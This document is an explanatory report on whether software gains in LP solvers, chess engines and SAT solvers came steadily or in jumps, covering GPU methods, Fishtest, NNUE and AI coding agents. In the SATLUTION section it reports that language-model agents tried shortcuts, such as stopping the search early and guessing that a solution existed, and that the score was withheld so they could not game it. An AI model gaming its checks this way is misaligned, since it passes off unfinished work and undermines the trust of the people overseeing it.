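Newer compilers also take longer to compile code. In the 2022 blog test, the later version of LLVM took 2.2 times as long to compile optimised code on the same machine. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) reports a steady rise in compilation time from GCC 5 to GCC 14. A developer who recompiles a solver after every small change therefore waits longer each time, unless they also have a faster computer.

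### Numerical libraries save trips to memory

BLAS is a widely used numerical library of standard routines for basic operations on vectors and matrices. LAPACK uses BLAS for larger tasks such as solving systems of equations. Because BLAS routines have standard names, a developer can switch to a version written for a newer processor without changing the rest of the program.

Much of the benefit comes from blocking, which means arranging the work so that the processor uses each number many times while it is in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used numbers. This saves time because a processor can do arithmetic far faster than it can fetch numbers from main memory.

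Take two 4 × 4 matrices. Their product has 16 entries, and each needs one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. Suppose the cache is too small to keep anything from one entry to the next:

- Computing the entries one at a time takes 16 × 8 = 128 fetches.
- Blocking splits each matrix into four 2 × 2 blocks. Each block of the product needs two pairs of blocks, and each pair contains 8 numbers. That takes 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 fetches.

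Both methods do the same 64 multiplications. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ fetches without blocking and 2n³/b with blocks of size b × b. For n = 1,000 and b = 100, the number of fetches falls from 2 billion to 20 million. The program won't run 100 times as fast, because the arithmetic still takes time and the cache saves some fetches even without blocking.

The best block size depends on the processor. An automatically tuned library such as ATLAS tests many sizes on the user's machine and keeps the fastest, which replaces weeks of work by a specialist.

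None of the solver comparisons isolates the gain from these libraries, so they can't show whether linear algebra improved suddenly or steadily. Li and colleagues ran a large matrix multiplication with both a hand-written blocked program and OpenBLAS, an open-source version of BLAS. However, they were studying processors and did not measure how much time the library saved.

The way a solver works limits how much a faster library could have sped it up. SAT solvers follow chains of true and false values and hardly use matrix arithmetic, so faster matrix routines can't have caused their jumps. Interior-point LP solvers can gain much more because, as Huang and colleagues explain, solving a system of equations usually takes the most time in each step. If solving these systems takes 80% of the running time and a new library doubles the speed of that part, the whole solver becomes about 1.7 times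 as fast.

Koch and colleagues listed faster matrix routines as only one of several causes of the ninefold LP gain since 2001, so the routines' share must be well below ninefold. That share could have arrived gradually or in a few steps.

### How PDLP solves a linear program

Graphics processors (GPUs) have thousands of small arithmetic units that can perform the same operation on many numbers at once. LP solvers gained little from them until researchers turned to first-order methods, which repeatedly take small steps in the direction that improves the solution fastest.

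The best-known LP solver of this kind is PDLP. According to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), it builds on a first-order method called primal-dual hybrid gradient, and most experts had long thought such methods couldn't reach high accuracy. Antonin Chambolle and Thomas Pock introduced the hybrid gradient method in 2011 for other problems, including image processing.

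The workshop from the earlier chapters shows how it works. There are d desks and c cabinets, which earn 5 and 4 each. The method also gives each resource a price, p for an hour of labour and q for a panel of wood, and works with a single formula:

5d + 4c + p(24 − 6d − 4c) + q(6 − d − 2c)

It adjusts the plan to raise this value and the prices to lower it. With a step size of 0.1, it proceeds like this:

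1. It starts with no furniture and prices of zero. A desk earns 5 and a cabinet 4, so it adds a tenth of each figure, which gives 0.5 desks and 0.4 cabinets.
2. It checks whether the workshop would run out of anything if the plan changed by the same amount again. There is plenty of labour and wood, so both prices stay at zero.
3. After four rounds, the plan is 2 desks and 1.6 cabinets. Another change of the same size would give 2.5 desks and 2 cabinets, which need 6.5 panels. Only 6 exist, so the price of wood rises to 0.05.
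4. After paying for wood, a desk now earns 4.95 and a cabinet 3.90, so the plan grows more slowly.

The plan eventually settles at 3 desks and 1.5 cabinets, with prices of 0.75 for labour and 0.50 for wood. At those prices, neither product earns more than its resources cost, so there is no reason to change the plan.

The simplex method reaches the same answer in two moves. With this step size, the plain first-order method needs roughly 1,600 rounds for each 10,000-fold reduction in the remaining error. PDLP needs fewer because it rescales the problem first and restarts from better points along the way, but high accuracy still takes many rounds.

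### Why the method suits GPUs

Each round takes very little computation. The solver multiplies the table of constraints by a list of numbers, once to update the plan and once to update the prices. It can calculate how much labour the plan uses without first calculating how much wood it uses, so with a million constraints it can do a million of these calculations side by side. *Accelerating a Linear Programming Algorithm on AMD GPUs* (2025) describes first-order methods as taking a very large number of steps that each need little computation.

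The simplex method takes fewer steps, but each one depends on the last. Within a step, the solver updates a stored set of equations and solves them by substitution, where it often needs one unknown before it can find the next, so most of a GPU's arithmetic units would be idle. Interior-point methods have more work that can be done in parallel, but solving their equations involves irregular patterns that are hard to divide evenly.

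PDLP needed some changes to run well on GPUs. Its original restart procedure was poorly suited to them, according to *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026). cuPDLP, a GPU version from 2023, uses different rules for when to restart and when to stop.

The first version of cuPDLP was written in Julia, a high-level language, and was among the first GPU programs of its kind to compete with commercial solvers on some large LPs. This example doesn't show how much longer the researchers would have needed without a high-level language.

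### The GPU benchmark in 2025 and 2026

Mittelmann tested GPU solvers in 2025 on Nvidia's H100 and repeated the test in 2026 on the newer B200. He used the 65 problems in his LP feasibility benchmark. A solver has to find a solution and a set of dual values that together show the solution is optimal, within a small error, but the solution doesn't have to be an exact corner of the feasible region. The table gives average times, with the number of problems solved in brackets.

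| Solver | Ordinary processor, 2025 | H100, 2025 | B200, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | 25.3 s (65) | 21.2 s (64) | 15.1 s (64) |
| cuOpt | – | 22.4 s (62) | 18.0 s (61) |
| cuPDLPx | – | 41.1 s (61) | 26.3 s (58) |
| cuPDLP | – | 47.1 s (56) | – |
| HPR-LP | – | 64.3 s (59) | 39.3 s (54) |
| PDLP | 421 s (50) | – | – |

In 2025, the best GPU solver was 1.2 times as fast as COPT on an ordinary processor and solved one fewer problem. With the B200 result, the ratio rises to 1.7, but the COPT figure in that comparison is a year older. Even 1.7 times isn't a large jump for typical problems in this benchmark, especially since the comparison ignores what the processors cost.

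The results look better on extremely large problems. In 2026, Mittelmann listed 12 LPs with between 6 million and 250 million variables. Between them, GPU solvers solved 11. cuPDLPx solved one of these, an LP for a travelling-salesman problem with 61 million variables, in under eight minutes. But no single solver solved more than eight of the 12, and COPT apparently ran out of memory on seven. The list doesn't include times for ordinary processors, so we can't calculate a speed-up from it.

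*H-PDLP* (2026), a paper by the developers of a newer GPU solver, reports larger gains. It compares the solver with Gurobi's CPU solvers on 383 MIPLIB problems, after dropping the requirement that some variables be whole numbers. With presolve and an accuracy of one part in 10,000, H-PDLP solved all 383 problems and averaged 1.07 seconds. Gurobi's interior-point solver solved 368 and averaged 8.77 seconds.

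### Accuracy decides where GPUs help

An accuracy of one part in 10,000 is enough for many plans. In the workshop, it would mean exceeding the 24 hours of labour by about nine seconds. But small errors can matter in branch and bound, where a slightly wrong bound could make the solver discard the case that contains the best answer.

With presolve, H-PDLP also solved 382 of the 383 MIPLIB problems and 47 of 49 LPs from Mittelmann's benchmark to an accuracy of one part in 100 million. First-order methods can therefore be more accurate than was once believed, but they slow down at this accuracy, and some runs reached the time limit.

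Mittelmann measured this cost on 21 quadratic programs, which are like LPs but have squares or products of variables in the objective. These are the results for cuOpt on the B200:

| Accuracy | Relative average time | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One part in 10,000 | 1 | 19 |
| One part in a million | 3.5 | 16 |
| One part in 100 million | 8.3 | 13 |

GPUs haven't brought a similar gain to MIP. In a 2026 test on 233 MIPLIB problems, cuOpt on an H100 GPU found feasible solutions to 225, and the open-source solver HiGHS found them for 212. But HiGHS proved its solution optimal on 97 problems, compared with 57 for cuOpt. A benchmark figure for a typical commercial solver is 180 such proofs.

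I think GPUs have ended the slow period in LP for very large problems where a small error is acceptable and the user doesn't need an exact corner. They may also have ended it for many medium-sized problems at that accuracy, if independent tests confirm the H-PDLP results. Evidence of a break is much weaker for users who need high accuracy or a corner from which to continue branching.

### How much of the gain comes from hardware?

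Much of PDLP's gain came from moving it to a GPU. In Mittelmann's 2025 results, cuPDLP on the H100 was nine times as fast as PDLP on an ordinary processor. The two use nearly the same algorithm, so most of the speedup probably comes from the hardware and from adapting the code to it.

Later GPU solvers also show some algorithmic progress. *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports that the new solver was two to six times as fast as cuPDLP. Both run on GPUs, so most of the difference should come from better methods and code. In Mittelmann's test, cuPDLPx solved five more problems but was only 1.15 times as fast on average.

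Average times fell by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 between Mittelmann's tests on the H100 and those on the B200. This drop doesn't measure the effect of the hardware alone, because Mittelmann also used new versions of the software in 2026, and three of the four solvers solved fewer problems than before.

On an ordinary processor, the first-order method PDLP took 17 times as long as COPT. Someone who compared LP algorithms only on such a machine would conclude that PDLP was a step backwards, much as the 2019 SAT solver looked unimpressive on a 1999 computer. This fits the second version of Hanson's idea, in which a method becomes worthwhile only once suitable hardware exists. But GPUs were already common in scientific computing when Chambolle and Pock published their method in 2011, and cuPDLP appeared twelve years later, so suitable hardware alone wasn't enough.

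## Did automated testing change the pace of chess engines?

The chess engine Stockfish began improving faster just after it adopted automated testing, and the faster pace lasted, but the strongest engines as a group kept improving at their old rate. Stockfish is an open-source program that began in November 2008 as a copy of an older engine, according to its *About* page. Since 2013, volunteers' computers have played well over 100 million games to test proposed changes to it.

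### What an Elo gap means

The Elo system turns a rating gap into an expected score, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth half a point. For a player who leads by d points, the expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 120 rating points gives an expected score of 0.67 per game. Over 100 games, that could mean 50 wins, 34 draws and 16 losses. A lead of 2 points gives an expected score of 0.5029, barely better than even.

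Ratings have no absolute meaning because they depend on results against particular opponents, as the Chessprogramming wiki explains. Testing an engine only against its own versions exaggerates the rating differences between them. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, notes that Stockfish 13 led Stockfish 3 by 631 points in the project's own tests but by only 379 on CCRL, a volunteer-run rating list that covers many engines.

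### Separating software from hardware

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its time, and the tester measures how little computing the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester measures how much computing the old engine needs to catch up. Each match gives a ratio of the old engine's computing to the new engine's. If the ratio is much larger in the second match, part of the progress came from adapting to bigger computers, as with the SAT solver that did well only on a 2019 machine.

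Hippke ran versions of both experiments with different engines. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he slowed Stockfish 8, from 2016, to the speeds of older PCs. At the speed of a 1997 PC, it reached the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. PC programs running on contemporary hardware did not reach that level until about 2006.

Stockfish 3 (2013) needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13 (2021). That is a software gain of about 56% a year, although Hippke tested only fast games. A good PC became about 8 times as fast over the same period. Giving Stockfish 3 that much extra computing raised its rating by 189 points, which is 50% of its gap to Stockfish 13 on the CCRL rating list and 30% of the gap in self-play. Software therefore contributed 50% to 70% of the progress.

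Over a longer period, hardware's share looks smaller. Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern server. It drew 18 and lost the rest. Moving Rebel to modern hardware closed only about 274 of the 1,215 Elo points between Rebel on a 1994 PC and Stockfish on a 2020 one, or 23%.

The shares of progress credited to software and hardware differ partly because extra computing helps less the more an engine already has, so there is no single correct split. Halving Stockfish 8's computing lowered its rating by 14 points at normal tournament speed, but by 335 points when it could examine only about 8,500 positions per move before the halving.

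### How Fishtest decides

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish contributor, opened the testing system Fishtest to volunteers in March 2013. When a developer submits a change, Fishtest sends the old and new source code to volunteers' computers. Each computer compiles both versions, plays them against each other and uploads the results.

Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential test, which repeatedly compares two hypotheses, for example that the change is worth nothing and that it is worth 2 points. The test stops once the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Clearly good or bad changes therefore finish quickly, and most of the computing goes to doubtful ones. (The limits are in "normalized Elo", a unit that makes the length of a test independent of the draw rate, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*.)

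The forum thread *Stockfish* records a typical success from May 2025. A small change to how the engine applies a penalty during its search passed in two stages:

| Stage | Games | Wins | Losses | Draws | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short games | 31,648 | 8,358 | 8,050 | 15,240 | 3.4 Elo |
| Longer games | 177,720 | 45,524 | 44,920 | 87,276 | 1.2 Elo |

In the second stage, the new version won only 604 more games than it lost. If their effects were additive, about 40 changes of that size would match the gain of a typical recent Stockfish release.

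Developers also use Fishtest to remove code. In the same month, a simpler way of managing the engine's memory passed a 50,528-game test designed to check that it did not significantly weaken play.

### Detecting a gain of 2 Elo

Suppose a developer wants to detect a gain of 2 Elo with a fixed number of games, allowing a 5% chance of accepting a useless change and a 5% chance of rejecting the good one:

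1. The gain raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.50288, a difference of 0.00288.
2. If 48% of games are draws, as in the short games above, the standard deviation of a single result is about 0.36.
3. The average over N games has a standard error of 0.36/√N.
4. For both error rates to be 5%, the difference must equal 3.29 standard errors.

This gives N = (3.29 × 0.36 / 0.00288)², or about 169,000 games. If each side has one minute of thinking time per game, testing one idea would take nearly eight months on one processor core, or two months on a four-core PC.

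Fishtest needs fewer games because it plays each opening twice, with colours swapped, and scores the two games as a pair. Many openings favour one side, so each engine often wins with the better side, and the pair doesn't show which engine is stronger. Scoring by pair removes this source of noise. In the short games above, it halves the variance, so about 84,000 games would be enough.

Larger gains take far fewer games to detect, because the number needed falls with the square of the gain. A 10-point gain needs about 7,000 games without pairing, or nine days on one core. Before Fishtest, a developer could manage that alone. Stockfish 2.2 gained 10 points in a developer's own test, according to the release notes on the project's old blog. But that gain was for the whole release, and he couldn't have measured the many small changes in it separately.

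By April 2015, Fishtest had played more than 165 million games, according to Chess for All Ages (2015). That is over 200,000 a day, enough to run the 169,000-game test daily.

### Stockfish before and after 2013

The best record on one fixed setup is Hair's *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*. He played 57 versions of Stockfish against each other on the same type of processor, with 100 games per pairing and about a minute per side. The table combines his ratings with release dates from Bird1F4's *Stockfish Battle Royale*.

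| Version | Released | Rating (Stockfish 8 = 0) | Yearly gain since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 | April 2013 | −445 | – |
| Stockfish 4 | August 2013 | −359 | 280 |
| Stockfish 5 | May 2014 | −238 | 156 |
| Stockfish 6 | January 2015 | −171 | 102 |
| Stockfish 7 | January 2016 | −91 | 86 |
| Stockfish 8 | November 2016 | 0 | 109 |

Stockfish improved very quickly for about a year and then at a steadier rate. Progress almost stopped for a while after version 8, and the April 2017 build was only 12 points stronger. The rates are high partly because Stockfish played only against itself. Chess for All Ages quotes a claim of 120 points in Fishtest's first 12 months, whereas Hair's builds from March 2013 and March 2014 are 206 points apart.

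Hair's series hardly covers the years before Fishtest, but it shows a possible sign of the problem that Fishtest solved. The builds in it from December 2012 and January 2013 were 32 and 19 points weaker than version 2.3.1, an earlier release, so the developers may have accepted harmful changes without noticing.

*The grand unified rating list 2013-05-12* (Lejeune, 2013), which combines almost 1.5 million games between many engines, shows the earlier trend. On one core, Stockfish rose from 3131 points with version 2.0.1 (about the start of 2011) to between 3181 and 3192 with version 3, a gain of 21 to 26 points a year.

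Comparing Stockfish with Houdini, a commercial engine, gives an estimate of the later rate on a similar scale. Stockfish 3 was 63 to 74 points behind Houdini 3 on Lejeune's list. Stockfish 8 was 139 points ahead of Houdini 3 on the CCRL figures in rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*. Stockfish therefore gained a little over 200 points in three and a half years, or about 60 a year. It then gained about 45 a year on the CCRL list from version 8 to the end of 2019.

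Stockfish's rate of improvement thus more than doubled in 2013 and stayed well above the old trend for over six years. This was a sustained increase in pace, not just a one-time jump, although the fastest period lasted only about a year.

### The strongest engines didn't speed up

The rating of the best engine available each year gives a different picture:

| List (one core) | Yearly gain, 2006–2012 | Yearly gain, 2012–2019 |
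|---|---|---|
| CCRL | 40 | 40 |
| CEGT | 44 | 48 |

Neither CCRL nor CEGT, another volunteer rating list, shows a clear break around 2013. On both lists, the best year before 2020 was 2008, five years before Fishtest, when the closed-source engine Rybka 3 gained 87 points on CCRL and 107 on CEGT.

Much of Stockfish's faster progress came from catching up with Houdini 3. Excluding the 63 to 74 points this took, it gained about 40 points a year up to version 8, the same as the leaders' earlier pace. Komodo, another commercial engine, led both lists in 2014 and 2015, so Fishtest didn't immediately put its users ahead.

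But the rivals are a poor control group, because their developers were also improving their testing. In the discussion of Hair's results, Kai Laskos notes that Houdini and Komodo had progressed almost as fast as Stockfish, and that competent testing tools had appeared in the previous five or so years. Hair adds that developing a strong engine used to be partly an art but had become an engineering process. Better testing could have kept all the leading engines improving at 40 points a year when they would otherwise have slowed down, but we can't tell from the ratings whether it did.

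### More people and more computers

The number of developers and the available computing power grew along with Fishtest. By May 2014 it had 744 testers and 52 developers. More developers meant more ideas, some of which would have helped even with worse testing. By April 2015, volunteers had supplied 250 years of processor time, equal to roughly 120 cores running continuously for two years.

The new system partly caused these changes. In the launch thread, *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, a developer described opening testing to the public as the last of the project's three milestones. One participant hoped that the page showing how many games each volunteer had contributed would encourage people to compete, like a scoreboard. Thousands of volunteers' computers would also have been of little use without software like Fishtest to distribute the games and combine the results.

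Stockfish's source code had been public since 2008, so open code alone can't explain a change in 2013. Fishtest's timing fits the change, and how it could have sped up progress is better documented than for any tool in the SAT or integer programming records. The speed-up probably came from the combination of testing software, volunteers and computing power. Separating their effects would have required a comparison with the same developers and computers working without a shared test system.

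### NNUE in 2020

A chess engine can't search every line of play to the end, so it needs an evaluation function to estimate how good a position is for each side. Until 2020, Stockfish's evaluation function used rules that programmers wrote by hand. Stockfish 12 introduced NNUE, an efficiently updatable neural network.

An ordinary neural network would recalculate everything for each new position, which is too slow for an engine that examines millions of them. NNUE reuses earlier calculations, since a move changes very little. Its first layer adds up a set of numbers for each piece on its square. When a knight moves, the engine subtracts the numbers for the old square and adds those for the new one. Lichess, a free chess site, calls this the main innovation and notes that Stockfish still runs on ordinary processors.

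The idea came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Hisayori Noda, a shogi programmer known as Nodchip, brought it to Stockfish in 2019, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

The size of the jump depends on the rating list. Schröder (2021), in *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, gives these gains from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12, which came out less than eight months apart:

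| Rating list | Gain |
|---|---|
| CCRL | 43 |
| CEGT | 95 |
| GRL | 116 |

Schröder thinks the lists disagree mainly because CCRL calculates its ratings with a different program, which may give draws more weight. The best engine gained 125 points on CEGT in 2020, the largest yearly gain in the record, while the 43-point gain on CCRL looks ordinary for a year.

Komodo also gained from NNUE. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) rates a version of Komodo with NNUE more than 100 points above the best version without it. Other improvements contributed to that gain, but the result suggests that an engine didn't need Fishtest to benefit from NNUE.

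Fishtest helped the Stockfish team measure and refine the new method. A series of 40,000-game tests in August 2020 showed a sharp rise in playing strength after the team added the network. Fishtest can also tune many settings together. It changes them all slightly at random, plays games and moves the settings in the direction that wins more often. But the jump in strength came from the new method, and Fishtest had already been running for seven years by then.

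NNUE looks more like a one-time gain in strength than the start of faster improvement. On the hobby rating list SCCT, Stockfish's rating rose from 3662 with version 12 to 3775 with version 16, or about 40 points a year, which is close to the rate before NNUE.

### Elo near perfect play

Stockfish has continued to improve. Its release notes report gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, 46 for both Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 18, and 44 for Stockfish 19, the latest version. These are best-case results against the previous numbered version, so they aren't directly comparable with the yearly gains on CCRL.

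Such gains are now hard to see in independent ratings because the best engines draw so often. On the SCCT list, Stockfish 12 drew 54% of its games and Stockfish 16 drew 78%. If an engine can force a draw in 90% of its games, even a perfect opponent can score only 55% against it, which limits the rating gap to 35 points.

John Kominek found signs of such a ceiling in an experiment he describes in *Real engine ELO*, a discussion started by De Billoëz (2026). He gave several Stockfish versions more and more computing per move and, at the higher levels, let each version play only itself. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 rose past 4000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3600. The newer versions levelled off because they could always draw a certain share of their games, even against opponents with more computing, and not because they are weaker.

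A steady yearly gain in Elo may therefore hide faster progress in the engine, and a shrinking gain doesn't prove that progress has slowed, so the rating lists are less useful for detecting a change of pace after 2020 than for judging Fishtest's first years. Graham Banks, who helps run CCRL, says in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024) that balanced openings contribute to the problem. Starting from positions that favour one side produces more wins and larger rating gaps, but the ratings then depend on which positions the tester picks.

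Measuring the time needed for equally good play avoids much of this compression. The Stockfish developers say that version 17 can analyse games at least 6 times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. The two releases are about three years apart, so this would be a gain of about 75% a year, compared with 56% between versions 3 and 13 in Hippke's experiment. This might be a real acceleration, but the two figures are based on different measures of quality.

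## Have AI coding agents produced a break in solver records?

Coding agents have improved SAT solvers in several experiments, but official contest results don't yet show a break that anyone can trace to them. The strongest claim comes from the chip maker NVIDIA. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a whole SAT solver. Its best solver beat the human winner of the 2025 SAT Competition by 13 problems, but only in NVIDIA's own runs outside the contest.

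### How SATLUTION rewrites a solver

The group started with five solvers from the 2024 competition, including the winning Kissat and BreakID-Kissat. Two versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the work, one as planner and the other as programmer. Each cycle had five steps:

1. The planning model read the code, the earlier scores and the notes on past failures, and wrote a plan for the next version.
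2. The coding model edited the solver's files and fixed any compilation errors.
3. A checking program ran the new version on 115 easy formulas. If it crashed or gave a wrong answer, the coding model had to repair it.
4. The checking program then tried harder problems with known answers. It tested every solution against the formula and passed every proof to a separate proof checker.
5. A cluster of about 800 machines ran the version on all 400 problems from the 2024 competition, and the results went back to the models.

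The system went through about 70 cycles. Because the cluster could run two solvers on all the problems at once, a full round took about 83 minutes, which is the competition's time limit of 5,000 seconds. A single machine could have needed 23 days to test one solver.

The checks were essential because, in early trials without a set of rules written by people, the models tried shortcuts such as stopping the search early and guessing that a solution existed. Of 20 trial cycles, 7 failed and 8 produced much slower solvers. Yu and colleagues wrote rules against such shortcuts, and the system added new ones after each failure. They also withheld the PAR-2 score until after cycle 33 to keep the models from gaming it. Even in the main run, 11 versions crashed on some problems, 4 failed the checks on answers or proofs, and 9 were much slower.

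SATLUTION also often had trouble running fully automatically, so its developers stepped in to deal with wrong answers and memory errors. In later cycles they chose the overall strategy, because the models' knowledge of SAT was too limited. The results are therefore evidence about people working with agents, which is still relevant here because people used all the other tools too.

### The result on the 2025 problems

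Yu and colleagues used only the 2024 problems for feedback and then tested the solvers on the 400 problems from 2025. The official results come from Codel and colleagues.

| Solver | Solved in NVIDIA's runs | Solved in the official contest |
|---|---|---|
| Three best SATLUTION solvers | 347, 345 and 344 | Not entered |
| AE-Kissat-MAB, official winner | 334 | 327 |
| Kissat-public, official runner-up | 331 | 321 |

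Yu and colleagues attribute the higher scores in their own runs to different hardware, which ran the solvers faster on average. Memory probably mattered too, since the official machines had only 30 GB and several runs crashed trying to use 20 GB.

The fair comparison is between 347 and 334, because both figures come from NVIDIA's machines. Comparing 347 with the official 327 would increase the lead from 13 problems to 20. The two human-written solvers solved 7 and 10 fewer problems in the official contest than in NVIDIA's runs. With a similar drop, the best SATLUTION solver would have solved 337 to 340 problems and still won.

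That estimate can't replace an official run. SATLUTION's checks used DRAT proofs, and some of its solvers included BreakID's symmetry breaking, which is hard to certify in that format. An official run could therefore find problems with the proofs. The three solvers were also the best of dozens of versions. If the group picked them by their scores on the 2025 problems, part of the lead is luck.

The 2025 set was also only partly new. Of its 400 problems, 184 were new submissions, 116 were unused submissions from earlier years, and 100 came from the anniversary collection. This mix affects the human-written solvers too, so it doesn't obviously favour SATLUTION.

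### How large is a lead of 13 problems?

Past winners' results on one fixed set of problems are a good measure of ordinary progress. According to figures from a talk by Biere, the 2015 winner solved 222 of the 2022 problems and the 2021 winner solved 284, a gain of about 10 problems a year. The 2023 winner solved 272, which lowers the average gain since 2015 to 6 a year. At these rates, a lead of 13 problems equals between one and two years of ordinary progress.

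The change from 2019 to 2020, when Kissat first won, was 31 problems on the same set. SATLUTION's lead is less than half of that and, at 3.9% of the human winner's score, is also below the 7% threshold used to identify seven jumps in the SAT Museum's data.

The lead looks somewhat larger when measured by PAR-2. With 400 problems and a limit of 5,000 seconds, each additional solved problem lowers the average by 12.5 to 25 seconds, depending on how long the solver takes. Thirteen problems lower it by 163 to 325 seconds, or 7% to 14% of the winner's official score of 2,265. PAR-2 on the 2022 set fell by 3.7% a year between 2008 and 2021, so the lead equals two to four years of progress at that rate. This estimate is rough because it mixes results from two sets of machines and ignores any change in speed on problems that both solvers solved.

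The chance that luck alone would produce a 13-problem lead depends on how many problems only one of the two solvers solved. Suppose SATLUTION solved 20 problems that the human winner missed, and missed 7 that the winner solved. Two equally good solvers would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. With 50 and 37, which is also a lead of 13, they would do so about 20% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, because problems from the same source tend to suit the same solver.

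The comparison with the 2025 winner also understates what SATLUTION achieved, because it started from 2024 solvers and first had to match a year of human work. Yu and colleagues say the improvements took weeks. They put the cost at $1,938 for the language models and $9,000 to $13,500 for 90,000 hours of processor time, not counting their own labour.

### How much came from combining existing solvers?

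Combining good solvers can raise a score without any new method. In the official 2025 results, the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 173 satisfiable problems and 154 unsatisfiable ones, while CaDiCaL solved 161 unsatisfiable ones. A solver that matched the better of the two on each kind would have solved 334 problems, 7 more than AE-Kissat-MAB.

SATLUTION's rules forbade running several solvers side by side, but the models could merge techniques from all five. The score improved fastest in the first 5 to 10 cycles, and Yu and colleagues cite combining the solvers' strengths as an example of the obvious improvements made then. On the 2024 problems, however, SATLUTION passed the human winner of 2025 only at around cycle 50, so it evidently needed later changes as well as the early merging to beat that solver.

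Many of those changes adapted known techniques, such as vivification, which shortens recorded clauses by testing whether some of their conditions are unnecessary. Heavy vivification helps prove that a formula has no solution, but it can slow the search when one exists. SATLUTION's models added a controller that measures how many conditions the solver removes for the effort it spends and adjusts the amount of vivification as it runs. Other changes stored the lists of watched literals in less memory.

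Nobody knows yet how much each change contributed. The project made 12,774 lines of changes to C and C++ code, and Yu and colleagues explain that the parts are too entangled to switch off separately in controlled tests.

A fair test of the agents would also compare them with other ways of using the same computers, such as giving them to SAT experts or running ordinary parameter tuning. The published SATLUTION results include neither comparison. Experts with 800 machines might have made rapid progress too, as Stockfish's developers did once Fishtest gave them more computing power.

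### Solvers tuned to one kind of problem

Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, did compare a language model with ordinary tuning. Their system, AutoModSAT, follows AutoSAT, a 2024 system that also used language models to improve a SAT solver. They considered Kissat and CaDiCaL too complicated for language models to modify effectively, so they wrote a simpler solver called ModSAT, with seven functions that the model could replace. (SATLUTION's models were editing Kissat's code in the same year.)

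The tests of AutoModSAT covered 11 families of problems: seven from the 2023 and 2024 SAT Competitions, three from a problem generator, and one made up of 50 problems from industrial chip design. For each family, the language model DeepSeek-V3 got 50 attempts to write better functions, and a conventional tuning program got 50 attempts to find better parameters for the existing solvers.

| AutoModSAT compared with | Result |
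|---|---|
| ModSAT | PAR-2 more than 40% lower |
| ModSAT with tuned parameters | PAR-2 30% lower |
| Kissat and CaDiCaL | PAR-2 more than 30% lower on average |
| Kissat and CaDiCaL with tuned parameters | Lowest PAR-2 on 8 of 11 families |

The second row is the best evidence that rewriting code brings gains beyond tuning, because the starting solver and the number of attempts are the same. One of the new functions decides when to restart, that is, when to drop the current guesses but keep what the solver has learned. It tracks two averages of the clause score introduced by Glucose, for which lower is better. After each dead end, the fast average moves a tenth of the way to the newest score and the slow one moves a hundredth. If the fast average is more than 1.2 times the slow one, the solver restarts completely.

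Suppose both averages are 10 and the next clauses all score 20. After three dead ends, the fast average is 12.7 and the slow one is 10.3. The ratio is 1.23, which is above 1.2, so the solver abandons this part of the search. Sun and colleagues warn that the model produced constants such as 1.2 with no explanation.

These percentages can't be compared with SATLUTION's lead, because AutoModSAT makes a different solver for each family. Its solvers did well on new problems from their own family but less well on others, since a setting that helps greatly on one family can be a bad choice for a general solver. On the Zamkeller family, for example, tuned Kissat did far better than AutoModSAT, and most of the gain from tuning came from switching off two simplification steps. One of these, variable elimination, is usually very effective.

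Competition scores also dilute such gains. The 2025 contest used at most 20 problems from each participant, or 5% of the set. If a change lowers PAR-2 by 40% on an average family of that size and doesn't affect the rest, the overall score falls by only 2%. If it also slows the solver by 3% on the other problems, the overall score gets slightly worse. A company that solves that kind of problem every day would still get the full 40% improvement.

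### Agents in the 2026 contests

The main-track winner of the 2026 SAT Competition, satsuma-iter+kissat, seems to owe its gain to better symmetry breaking. SAtRes lists the winners of all three tracks and doesn't connect any of them with coding agents. But teams may have used agents without saying so. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* require a description of the solver's methods but contain nothing about AI-written code.

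Agents could make it easy to submit many slightly different solvers. The SAT Competition rules limit each person to four solvers in the main track, but the limit was the same in 2024, so it was not a response to agents. SAT 2026, the conference that hosted the contest, restricts AI-generated text in papers, which doesn't affect the solvers.

The clearest agent-written entry in these contests was Thornbill, a constraint programming solver designed to run on microcontrollers. In constraint programming, a problem can include ready-made conditions such as "no two jobs overlap". According to Thornbill's description on MiniZinc, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code wrote all of its code under close human supervision. MiniZinc's yearly challenge had 17 regular entrants and 14 systems, including Thornbill, that the organisers added or received late (MiniZinc, 2026).

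Thornbill wasn't eligible for prizes, so it has no official placing. Google's OR-Tools CP-SAT won four of the five categories, and Huawei's QiuQi-MIXSolver won the fifth, local search. Thornbill shows that agents can write a working constraint solver, but it doesn't show that they can improve on the best one.

Agents have reached a similar stage in SMT solving. SMT extends SAT with facts about things like numbers, arrays and functions. In its simplest branch, the only fact about functions is that equal inputs give equal outputs, so a solver can reject a formula that makes a equal to b but f(a) different from f(b). In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a coding agent build a complete solver for this branch without any human-written code, and they describe it as competitive on standard problems. The agent implemented a known algorithm, so this was a fast way to catch up with existing solvers.

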